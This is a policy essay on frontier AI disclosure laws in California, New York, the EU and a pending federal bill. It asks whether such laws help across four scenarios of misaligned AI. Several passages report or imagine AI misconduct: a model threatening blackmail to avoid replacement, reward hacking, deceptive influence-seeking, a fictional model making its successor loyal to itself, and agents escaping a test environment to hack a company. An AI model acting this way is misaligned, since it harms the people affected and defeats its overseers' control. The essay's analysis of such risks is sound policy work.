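# Disclosure Laws for Frontier AI: Do They Help Whichever Way Misaligned AI Goes Wrong?

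## Misaligned AI and the turn to disclosure laws

Frontier AI disclosure laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell the public or a government office what those models can do, how the company manages the risks, and what has gone wrong. California enacted one in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act contains comparable duties. These duties are disclosure mandates, which require companies to give information but not to meet a set level of safety.

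Much of the concern behind these laws is about misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. People who share this concern disagree about how such systems would cause harm. Some picture a single system seizing power almost overnight, while others picture humans losing influence so slowly that nobody really notices. A law suited to one of these scenarios may not help with the other.

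### Frontier models, misalignment and threat models

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that is expensive to train and can be used to build many different applications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models of their day. Its examples from March 2025, which include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, show how fast such a list goes out of date. Statutes need a firmer definition, so the US state laws use computing power and cover models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, but it is a fair one as long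 as progress comes mostly from using more of it.

A boat-racing game is a simple example of misalignment. The California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its bill analysis *SB 53*, retells a story about Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, who was developing a system that taught itself to play the game. Amodei wanted it to race well, but it learned by trying to score points. It found a harbour where power-ups kept reappearing and drove in circles there, ramming other boats and catching fire, because this earned more points than winning the race.

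Frontier models raise the same problem. Engineers train a very large neural network and then observe what it does, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A company can write down the goals and rules it wants the model to follow and train the model on that document. But Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that the company can check whether the training worked only by observing behaviour, and a model may behave well for more than one reason. In one Anthropic experiment that the Assembly committee describes, researchers let a Claude model learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. The set-up was contrived, and experts disagree a good deal about what such results mean for ordinary use. Bommasani and colleagues add that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so a clean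 test result may be less reliable than it looks. The ultimate worry is loss of control, where a developer can no longer direct, restrict or stop its own system.

A threat model specifies who or what causes a harm, by which steps and how fast. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a method for building one. It classifies each risk along several dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether one agent or many bring it about, and whether the causal chain is linear. It then maps the path from hazard to harm. In its chart for gradual loss of control, capable AI leads to widespread use, widespread use pushes people out of paid work, and people without work cannot afford what they need to live. Managing this risk then depends largely on how society absorbs AI and provides for people, and rather little on what happens in the laboratory.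 Threat models matter for law because a measure that works well against one threat can do nothing about another.

### Four scenarios

In the conventional picture of an AI takeover, one powerful system deceives its makers for a while, then acts abruptly and gains an advantage that nobody can reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith among the writers who have described rapid catastrophes of this kind. Newcomers tend to find the deception far-fetched, but Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, explains how it could arise without malice. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence and understands its situation will also perform well, because that is how it gets influence. Testing such a system for niceness mostly gives it a reason to seem nice, and it no longer has that reason once it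 is strong enough that nobody could stop it.

Christiano does not know how often training would produce systems like this. He thinks that because engineers improve models in small steps, they might reach one that roughly does the right thing before any influence-seeking model is clever enough to hide what it is doing. He also doubts what he calls the stereotyped version, with a single villainous AI, although he allows that very fast progress would bring events closer to it, with them playing out inside one laboratory. In a reply to the essay, Wei Dai still found the stereotype quite plausible if a large stock of hardware was already available when the last technical advance needed was made.

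Gradual disempowerment can happen without AI deceiving anyone or seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because they need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP and payment for labour around 60%. If AI does the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and as people lose their wages they also lose much of their influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that don't, and the winners can use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. The economy may grow rapidly while this happens. Christiano describes a related scenario in which AI keeps getting better at improving whatever people can measure, such as profits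 or reported crime, while the things those measures were meant to track get worse. He thinks there may never be a single moment when people agree that something has gone wrong.

The word "misaligned" is an awkward fit for this scenario, because each AI system in it may do exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and they apply the term to whole societies as well as to machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* disputes the mechanisms in this account and in a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The scenario still belongs here because people who fear AI for this reason support many of the same laws as people who fear a takeover.

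In multipolar failure, harm comes from the interaction of many developers and systems, not from any one of them. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest carry on and the straggler soon catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. His main example is the "Production Web", in which competing companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another, faster than any bank or regulator can follow, while people enjoy a flood of cheap goods. By the time everyone sees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the companies are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. Critch retells the story with engineers automated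 before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves, but the ending is the same because competitive pressure drives all three versions.

Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one AI system or one company would not be enough. The Production Web is slow, so it overlaps with gradual disempowerment, but he thinks processes of this kind can also run quickly. Multipolar failure is distinct because no single party's conduct explains the outcome, so a regulator could not solve the problem simply by correcting one party's conduct.

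The fourth scenario is corrupted succession, in which a company uses a misaligned system for its own AI research and that system shapes its successors. *AI 2027* tells this story month by month. A fictional company, OpenBrain, runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 as its research staff. They make a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week, and the human researchers can barely follow the work. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could reward honest claims over merely plausible ones only in a narrow range of cases. Its job is to design the next model, Agent-5, and it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself instead of to the company's written rules. It doesn't try to break out of the data centre because it can carry out this plan from inside.

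All of this is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any release. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement covers only external deployment, so the British government learns nothing. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later variation on the same story, gives OpenBrain two rivals that trail it by only a month, which makes the plot somewhat closer to Critch's.

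*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people, but it is still one imagined path. The team behind it has since explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Christiano writes, "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." That seems right, and it is a reason to consider several scenarios at once, because a policy that depends on one of them coming true in detail is unlikely to help.

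### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's lawmakers first tried to regulate conduct rather than disclosure, with Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and the bill forbade the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have issued guidance and updated which models the bill covered. If a model caused death, injury or damage to property, the developer would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

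Eight of California's own members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", the San Francisco news site Mission Local recounted in 2026. Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly committee quotes, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller and more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where and why people used a system. Yet he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted a law based on better evidence, and he asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead the work of gathering it.

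Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The report takes no position on any particular bill, but its approach, "trust but verify", has shaped the laws since. The working group argues that policy should draw on developers' expertise, because developers know more about their models than anyone else. It bases the case for verification on history. Tobacco companies paid for research that confirmed the dangers of smoking while publicly stressing how uncertain the science was. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with considerable accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but they warn that an industry can hold the decisive evidence and keep it to itself. They therefore recommend that developers publish information about risks and safety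 practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and independent testers, and that a system collect reports of harmful events. They add that transparency alone is insufficient, because companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence exists.

Disclosure laws appeal to legislatures that have little evidence to go on because they produce information that helps lawmakers write better laws later. They also do not require lawmakers to decide first which experts are right about the danger.

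Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, followed the report, and the Assembly committee called it a "very light-touch approach". As the bill moved through the legislature, its drafters made it lighter still to meet objections. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosures and required developers to send confidential summaries to the state instead. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. Newsom signed it in September 2025. On paper, then, the negotiations left the law relying more on trust in developers and less on verification of their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of the law's first year, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) still describe it as a way for government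 bodies to check what the industry claims, but they add that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

Regret over the veto grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another technology company. State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, though as the bill's author he is not a neutral judge. Two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing it.

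California arrived at a disclosure law after a veto, a shortage of evidence and much bargaining. Nobody had shown that disclosure suits every route by which misaligned AI might do harm, and the scenarios give some grounds for doubt. If a takeover starts with deception, the developer may not know about the deception. Gradual disempowerment may never produce an incident to report. In one version of Critch's story, governments demand regular and detailed reports from the automated companies, and other countries then attract those companies with looser rules. In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times* and Congress issues subpoenas, but a joint committee of company and government representatives still votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Can a law that makes companies disclose information, but leaves most of the response to others, help in all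 four cases?

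## What developers must disclose, to whom and when

Whether disclosure laws help depends partly on what a company has to write down, who gets to read it and how soon. Much of the required information goes in confidence to a government office, so the public will learn less than the word "disclosure" suggests.

### How disclosure differs from other rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act illustrates how a disclosure mandate differs from other kinds of rule, because it began as a stronger law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley's guide to the changes, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, describes what lawmakers removed.

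The amended act lacks two provisions that were in the original. The first prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a safety standard, because it made releasing some models unlawful however candidly the company described them. The second required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the findings. An audit gives readers an outsider's view of the company's claims.

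California now regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, firms selling certain AI audits must register with the state from 2029, and those with proven expertise can seek official recognition as "independent verification organizations". Liability, which makes a company pay for harm after it has happened, might persuade developers to commission an audit, because SB 813 makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if somebody later sues over damage from the model. New York's RAISE Act gives injured people no new right to sue.

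A licence is permission that a company must get before it acts. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026 would require something close to one. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before release, and they could generally deploy it only after following the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its own deadline, the company could deploy the model anyway. The RAISE Act also resembles a licensing law in one respect, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. That statement covers the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners, but not the model's safety.

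The White House accord of September 2026, which six technology companies signed, is a voluntary pledge with no legal force, so a signatory that breaks it may be embarrassed but has not broken the law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is also voluntary for developers. It directs agencies to set up a scheme under which companies can show the government a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and MeriTalk notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

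### Capabilities

In California and New York, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Companies already publish similar documents, usually called model cards or system cards, and one of these meets the requirement if it contains the required information. Every frontier developer must give the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use, but readers can learn little from these details about what the model can do.

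The more useful requirements apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum post that goes through the statute provision by provision, lists the results of those assessments among the required disclosures. A company assessing catastrophic risk has to consider dangerous capabilities, including whether its model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control. A reader worried about misalignment would probably look first at what the company found about control.

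Neither state specifies which tests companies must run or how long the summary must be, so reports on two similar models may be hard to compare. Companies can redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if they justify the redactions.

However, SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. One commenter on the forum post objected that this gives companies a reason to say nothing. Another replied that the law also makes them publish frameworks and risk summaries, so they can't avoid the subject. The reply works for those documents, but I doubt it is complete, because it is still safer for companies to say nothing in interviews and blog posts, where no law makes them speak.

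The European Union relies more on disclosure to the regulator. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with what it calls systemic risk, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs the code gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the European market. The report must contain the risk assessment and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The developer publishes at most a summary, and only if publication would help people assess or reduce the risk.

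### Safety practices

A transparency report covers one model. A large developer in California or New York must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers its overall approach. The law firm Wiley lists the required topics, which New York copied from California, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The developer must explain what thresholds it uses to decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does when a model reaches one. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, responds to incidents, and protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The framework must cover risks from internal use too. In California, a developer that changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and explain why it made the changes.

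Developers only have to describe their thresholds, so a company can comply by publishing lax ones. But in both states, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty. This makes the framework stronger than a pledge but weaker than a safety standard, because the company chooses the terms that the law enforces. A precise framework is also riskier for a company to publish than a vague one, because a prosecutor can more easily show that the company broke it.

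In Europe, signatories of the Code send their unredacted frameworks to the AI Office within five business days of adopting them. The public may see a summary instead, as with Model Reports.

### Incidents

Incident reports go to the authorities, and the public doesn't see them. Under the California statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The statute doesn't require logs, an analysis of causes or an account of what the company did next,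 though a developer may amend its report if it learns more. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and the period may also start sooner. According to Wiley, it starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If engineers found alarming records on a Monday and took two weeks to confirm what they meant, the New York report could be due that Thursday. The California report would be due about four weeks after that Monday if "discovering" an incident means confirming it. New York's reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules that require further reporting. Cooley points out that California's law doesn't grant a similar power.

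European reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. Under the Code of Practice, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The AI Act itself requires reports "without undue delay".

In California, incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists can't get them through a records request. Officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and combined form. New York's equivalent begins in January 2028. Some secrecy makes sense,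 because a detailed account of how a model got past its safeguards could show how to do it again. But so few companies build frontier models that a report may have to leave out most of the instructive details of an incident to keep the companies anonymous.

California also has an exception that could leave its own officials uninformed. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to the state's, and developers can then comply with the federal rule instead. The statute explicitly allows this even if the federal rule doesn't require developers to report to California. New York has a similar arrangement, but Cooley notes that developers who use it must send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time.

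### Internal deployment

The public can read very little about models used inside the company beyond the general description in the framework, and the specific information goes to the state. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page where the California emergency office takes reports, quotes the requirement that a large developer send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives written notice of. New York also sets a three-month schedule, but according to Cooley, the regulator has to agree to a different one.

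"Any assessment" is a fairly loose phrase. The developer summarises the assessments it has made, but this provision does not set how many it must make or how thorough they should be. The company's framework must describe how it assesses internal risk, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, so a company that assessed nothing would probably be breaking its own published promises. Officials receive only the summaries, which are exempt from public records requests and which California must restrict to people with a specific need to know.

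This matters most for corrupted succession. The fictional OpenBrain did not have to tell the British government anything about its internal models, but a real company in California would have to send the state some information about its own. The state might receive it up to three months later, which is a very long time at the pace of research in that story.

SB 53 also helps internal information get out by protecting certain employees who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. New York's original act protected whistleblowers too, but the amended version has no such section.

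### The federal bill and the state laws

Illinois's SB 315 is the third state law of this kind, and all three could lose much of their effect if Congress passes a law that overrides them. The leading candidate is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a pending bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further than the state laws in several respects. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, which would limit how vague they could be. Large developers would undergo a yearly independent audit and publish a redacted report of it. The very largest would also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate for both internal use and released models,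 and to report at least every six months. If a company redacted a public document, the Under Secretary would receive the full version. The bill would also go beyond disclosure by allowing the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model in an emergency.

Incident reports under the FRONTIER Act would be confidential, however. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin said a model's recent escape from its developer's testing environment was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, a developer would report such an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, and state attorneys general could ask for the reports too. The public would get a yearly anonymised summary, much as in California.

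The effect on state law has been the most contested part from the start. An earlier and much longer draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, contained a three-year override, or preemption, of state laws on AI development, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it.

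FRONTIER has a narrower clause with no time limit. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets, which suggests that the word "new" does not spare laws already on the books. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, regulate those who deploy and use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

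Trahan has since changed course, releasing an outline on 19 November of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. The full text was still unpublished ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, a case very close to the corrupted succession scenario. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

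A federal floor would avoid the worst outcome for disclosure, in which a federal law removed the state duties and replaced them with weaker ones. But it would also create disputes over which law is stronger, because each is stronger in some respects. FRONTIER has a shorter reporting deadline than California and requires audits, while California protects whistleblowers, which the reporting duties in FRONTIER as introduced do not. Somebody would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single provisions, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who.

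None of this is likely to be settled soon. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers while Trump remains president. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

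The White House has meanwhile tried to limit state AI regulation without a federal statute. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 the administration wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate opposing a bill that resembled SB 53, and the bill died there. Such pressure can stop a state from passing a law but doesn't repeal existing ones, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

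The table compares the main duties. Under the state laws, the duties on safety practices and internal deployment apply only to large developers.

| Object | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | EU AI Act with Code of Practice | FRONTIER bill as introduced (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and risk assessments | Public, by release | Public, by release | AI Office, by release in the EU | Public, by release |
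| Safety practices | Public; changes within 30 days | Public; updated yearly or after a material change | AI Office, within 5 business days of adoption | Public; reasons for material changes within 30 days; yearly audit |
| Incidents | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; suitable authority, 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours; law enforcement or public safety agency, 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | AI Office, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Under Secretary of Commerce, 72 hours; law enforcement, 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
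| Internal deployment | Office of Emergency Services, every 3 months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Office in the Department of Financial Services, every 3 months or as agreed | No separate periodic report | Under Secretary of Commerce, every 3 months or as agreed |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

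The penalties differ more than the duties do. In California, the smallest company that counts as large, with just over $500 million in annual revenue, would pay at most about $1 million for one violation, or 0.2% of that revenue. For larger companies, the maximum is a smaller share of revenue. Under FRONTIER, a developer that reported an incident 30 days late could owe $30 million.

### One model, from January to June

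Suppose a large developer operating in California and New York finishes training a model in January 2027, starts using it internally on 1 March and releases it on 15 June. How much could a reporter learn from the disclosures the law requires?

In January she can read the company's framework, which covers its models in general and doesn't have to mention this one. Neither state requires the company to announce that it has trained a new model. If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, it must notify the European Commission, but not her, within two weeks of learning that the model meets, or will meet, the AI Act's computing threshold.

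On 1 March employees start using the model, perhaps to write code for its successor, and again the company has no duty to tell the public. Suppose the company sends its internal-use summaries to the two states at the end of each quarter. If it has finished its risk assessment by 31 March, officials learn of the risk within a month. If it finishes in April, it need not send the summary until 30 June, two weeks after the model goes on sale.

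If the company discovers a critical safety incident involving the model on 10 April, it must notify New York by 13 April and California by 25 April. The reporter will learn of the incident only if the company chooses to disclose it or someone leaks it.

On 15 June the company publishes its transparency report, the first document about the model that the states require the company to show her. It comes about five months after training ended and three and a half months after internal use began. The report tells her whether outsiders took part in the risk assessments and summarizes the results. It does not have to cover past incidents, so it might not mention the April incident, although the law bars the company from making misleading claims about catastrophic risk. Both states are due to produce their yearly summaries in January 2028, and she may learn from them that some developer had some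 kind of incident.

If the company had decided in June to keep the model for its own use, it would never have to publish a transparency report. State officials would still receive quarterly summaries, but the reporter might never learn that the model existed.

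## The claim that disclosure helps in every scenario

Disclosure laws have support from people who agree about little else in AI policy. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes a growing coalition for transparency that includes the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The article argues that when AI advances fast, transparency may be the only way for outsiders to learn whether companies are responding adequately. The coalition's members can disagree about which scenario is coming, as long as they all expect disclosure to help.

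### What supporters propose

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo still disagreed about SB 1047 when they wrote *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) for TIME, a few weeks after Newsom's veto. Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI and later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Ball was a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center and has since joined OpenAI. They agreed that nobody knows how far AI will advance in the next decade. It might matter about as much as word processing or the internet did, or it might become smarter and more generally capable than people. They also agreed that a few companies have the best evidence and rarely publish their research. A public that doesn't know what these companies are building could end up with harmful laws or without laws it needs. Better information makes both mistakes less likely, so people can support disclosure whichever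 mistake worries them more.

The proposal has four parts. A company would tell the public when it first saw that a model had reached a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan, without revealing how it got there. It could report this through the federal AI Safety Institute, which could withhold the company's name. The company would also publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, so that users could tell intended behaviour from unintended. It would publish its safety cases, which are its reasons for thinking its models will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe, but regulators would not have to approve them. Finally, the law would protect employees who report extreme risks or violations of the law.

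This is more than the states later required. If these rules had applied to the model trained in January, the reporter could have learned well before June that some company had reached a major new capability, even if she never learned which one.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) is closer to the laws that passed. It presents disclosure as an interim step while governments, companies and academics develop agreed safety standards. Under its proposal, the largest developers would publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including harm from misaligned models acting autonomously, and certify that they were following it. They would also publish a summary of their tests when they deployed a model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would cover an employee who exposed the lie. Anthropic argues that rigid standards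 would be counterproductive because testing methods go out of date within months. It acknowledges that people disagree about whether and when AI could be catastrophic, and says disclosure would help give policymakers the evidence to decide on further rules.

Anthropic has an interest in a disclosure law. It already publishes the kind of documents the law would require, so complying would take little extra work, and the law would stop competitors from abandoning the practice. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the proposal also leaves out mandatory independent audits, which would be more demanding.

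Both proposals respond to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Bommasani and colleagues quote an earlier version of the dilemma, which adds that waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities leap suddenly. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as an attempt to ease the dilemma by generating evidence for later policy.

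Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that weak scientific understanding can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those can produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, reports on risk assessments and incident reporting, and call them all "fully risk-agnostic". The main drawback they foresee for registration is that some companies will do more paperwork than regulators intended.

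Some survey evidence also supports the claim. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked experts about 27 measures. Incident reporting combined with the sharing of security information was one of three measures that received more than 60% agreement in all four risk areas in the survey. The other two were pre-deployment risk assessments and third-party pre-deployment audits. The survey recorded what experts expected to work, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect.

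Disclosure doesn't entirely avoid the evidence dilemma, because lawmakers can entrench a bad disclosure rule too. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early design choices shape policy for a long time. If a reporting form covers only sudden accidents, officials may spend years collecting evidence only about those. Disclosure is also less useful in a sudden leap, the case where waiting is dangerous, because new evidence needs time to have an effect.

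Some advocates of transparency want much more than published documents. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, part of a project that envisions a US-China deal on safe AI development, discusses who should see algorithmic secrets, who should have real-time access to data centres and how soon outsiders should learn about experiments. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that full openness would make rules for AI alignment far easier to work out and enforce. These arguments may be good, but they don't automatically apply to existing laws, because live access to a data centre could reveal a problem that a quarterly summary would miss.

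### Three readings of the claim

A measure is threat-model-agnostic if it helps, or at least doesn't hurt, under every threat model being considered. People use the idea to make claims of quite different strength.

The strongest version of the claim is that disclosure is the best available measure in every scenario. Decision theorists would call this dominance. According to *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature*, a university teaching page, one strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every contingency and better in at least one. If disclosure dominated every alternative, a government that could adopt only one measure would have no reason to pick anything else.

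A more modest reading is that a disclosure law makes no scenario worse than it would be without the law. This could be true even if licensing or another policy would work better.

The remaining reading compares policies by regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a climate-policy paper, defines regret as the difference between the outcome a decision produced and the best possible outcome. The method, which the paper applies across 100 model structures, is to pick the policy whose largest regret in any scenario is smallest. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), planners like this method because it doesn't require probabilities and gives weight to scenarios where the choice makes a real difference. A rule that considered only the worst outcome might let one disaster settle the decision, even if every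 policy did almost equally badly in it.

The imaginary scores below show how the readings come apart. Higher is better, and having no new law counts as zero in each scenario.

| Policy | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Multipolar failure | Corrupted succession | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Disclosure mandate | 3 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Licensing | 6 | −4 | −3 | 7 | 9 |
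| Sharing AI profits with citizens | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

In this table, disclosure fails on dominance because it isn't the best policy in any scenario, and on harmlessness because it does slight harm under multipolar failure. But its largest regret is smaller than any other policy's. That regret is 4, under gradual disempowerment, where disclosure scores 1 and the best policy scores 5. Sharing profits never does harm, yet its largest regret is 7 because it does nothing about corrupted succession, where licensing scores 7.

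Gray points out in *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance* that when we minimise regret, adding an option can change the ranking of the existing ones. Suppose lawmakers also consider banning AI from most jobs, and the ban scores 9 under gradual disempowerment, −5 under takeover and 0 in the other two scenarios. Disclosure now falls 8 points short of the best score under gradual disempowerment, so its largest regret doubles to 8. Sharing profits, whose largest regret is still 7, moves into first place. The ban changes the ranking even though its own largest regret is 11, so nobody using the method would choose it. A claim that disclosure minimises regret therefore means little unless its supporters say which alternatives they compared it with.

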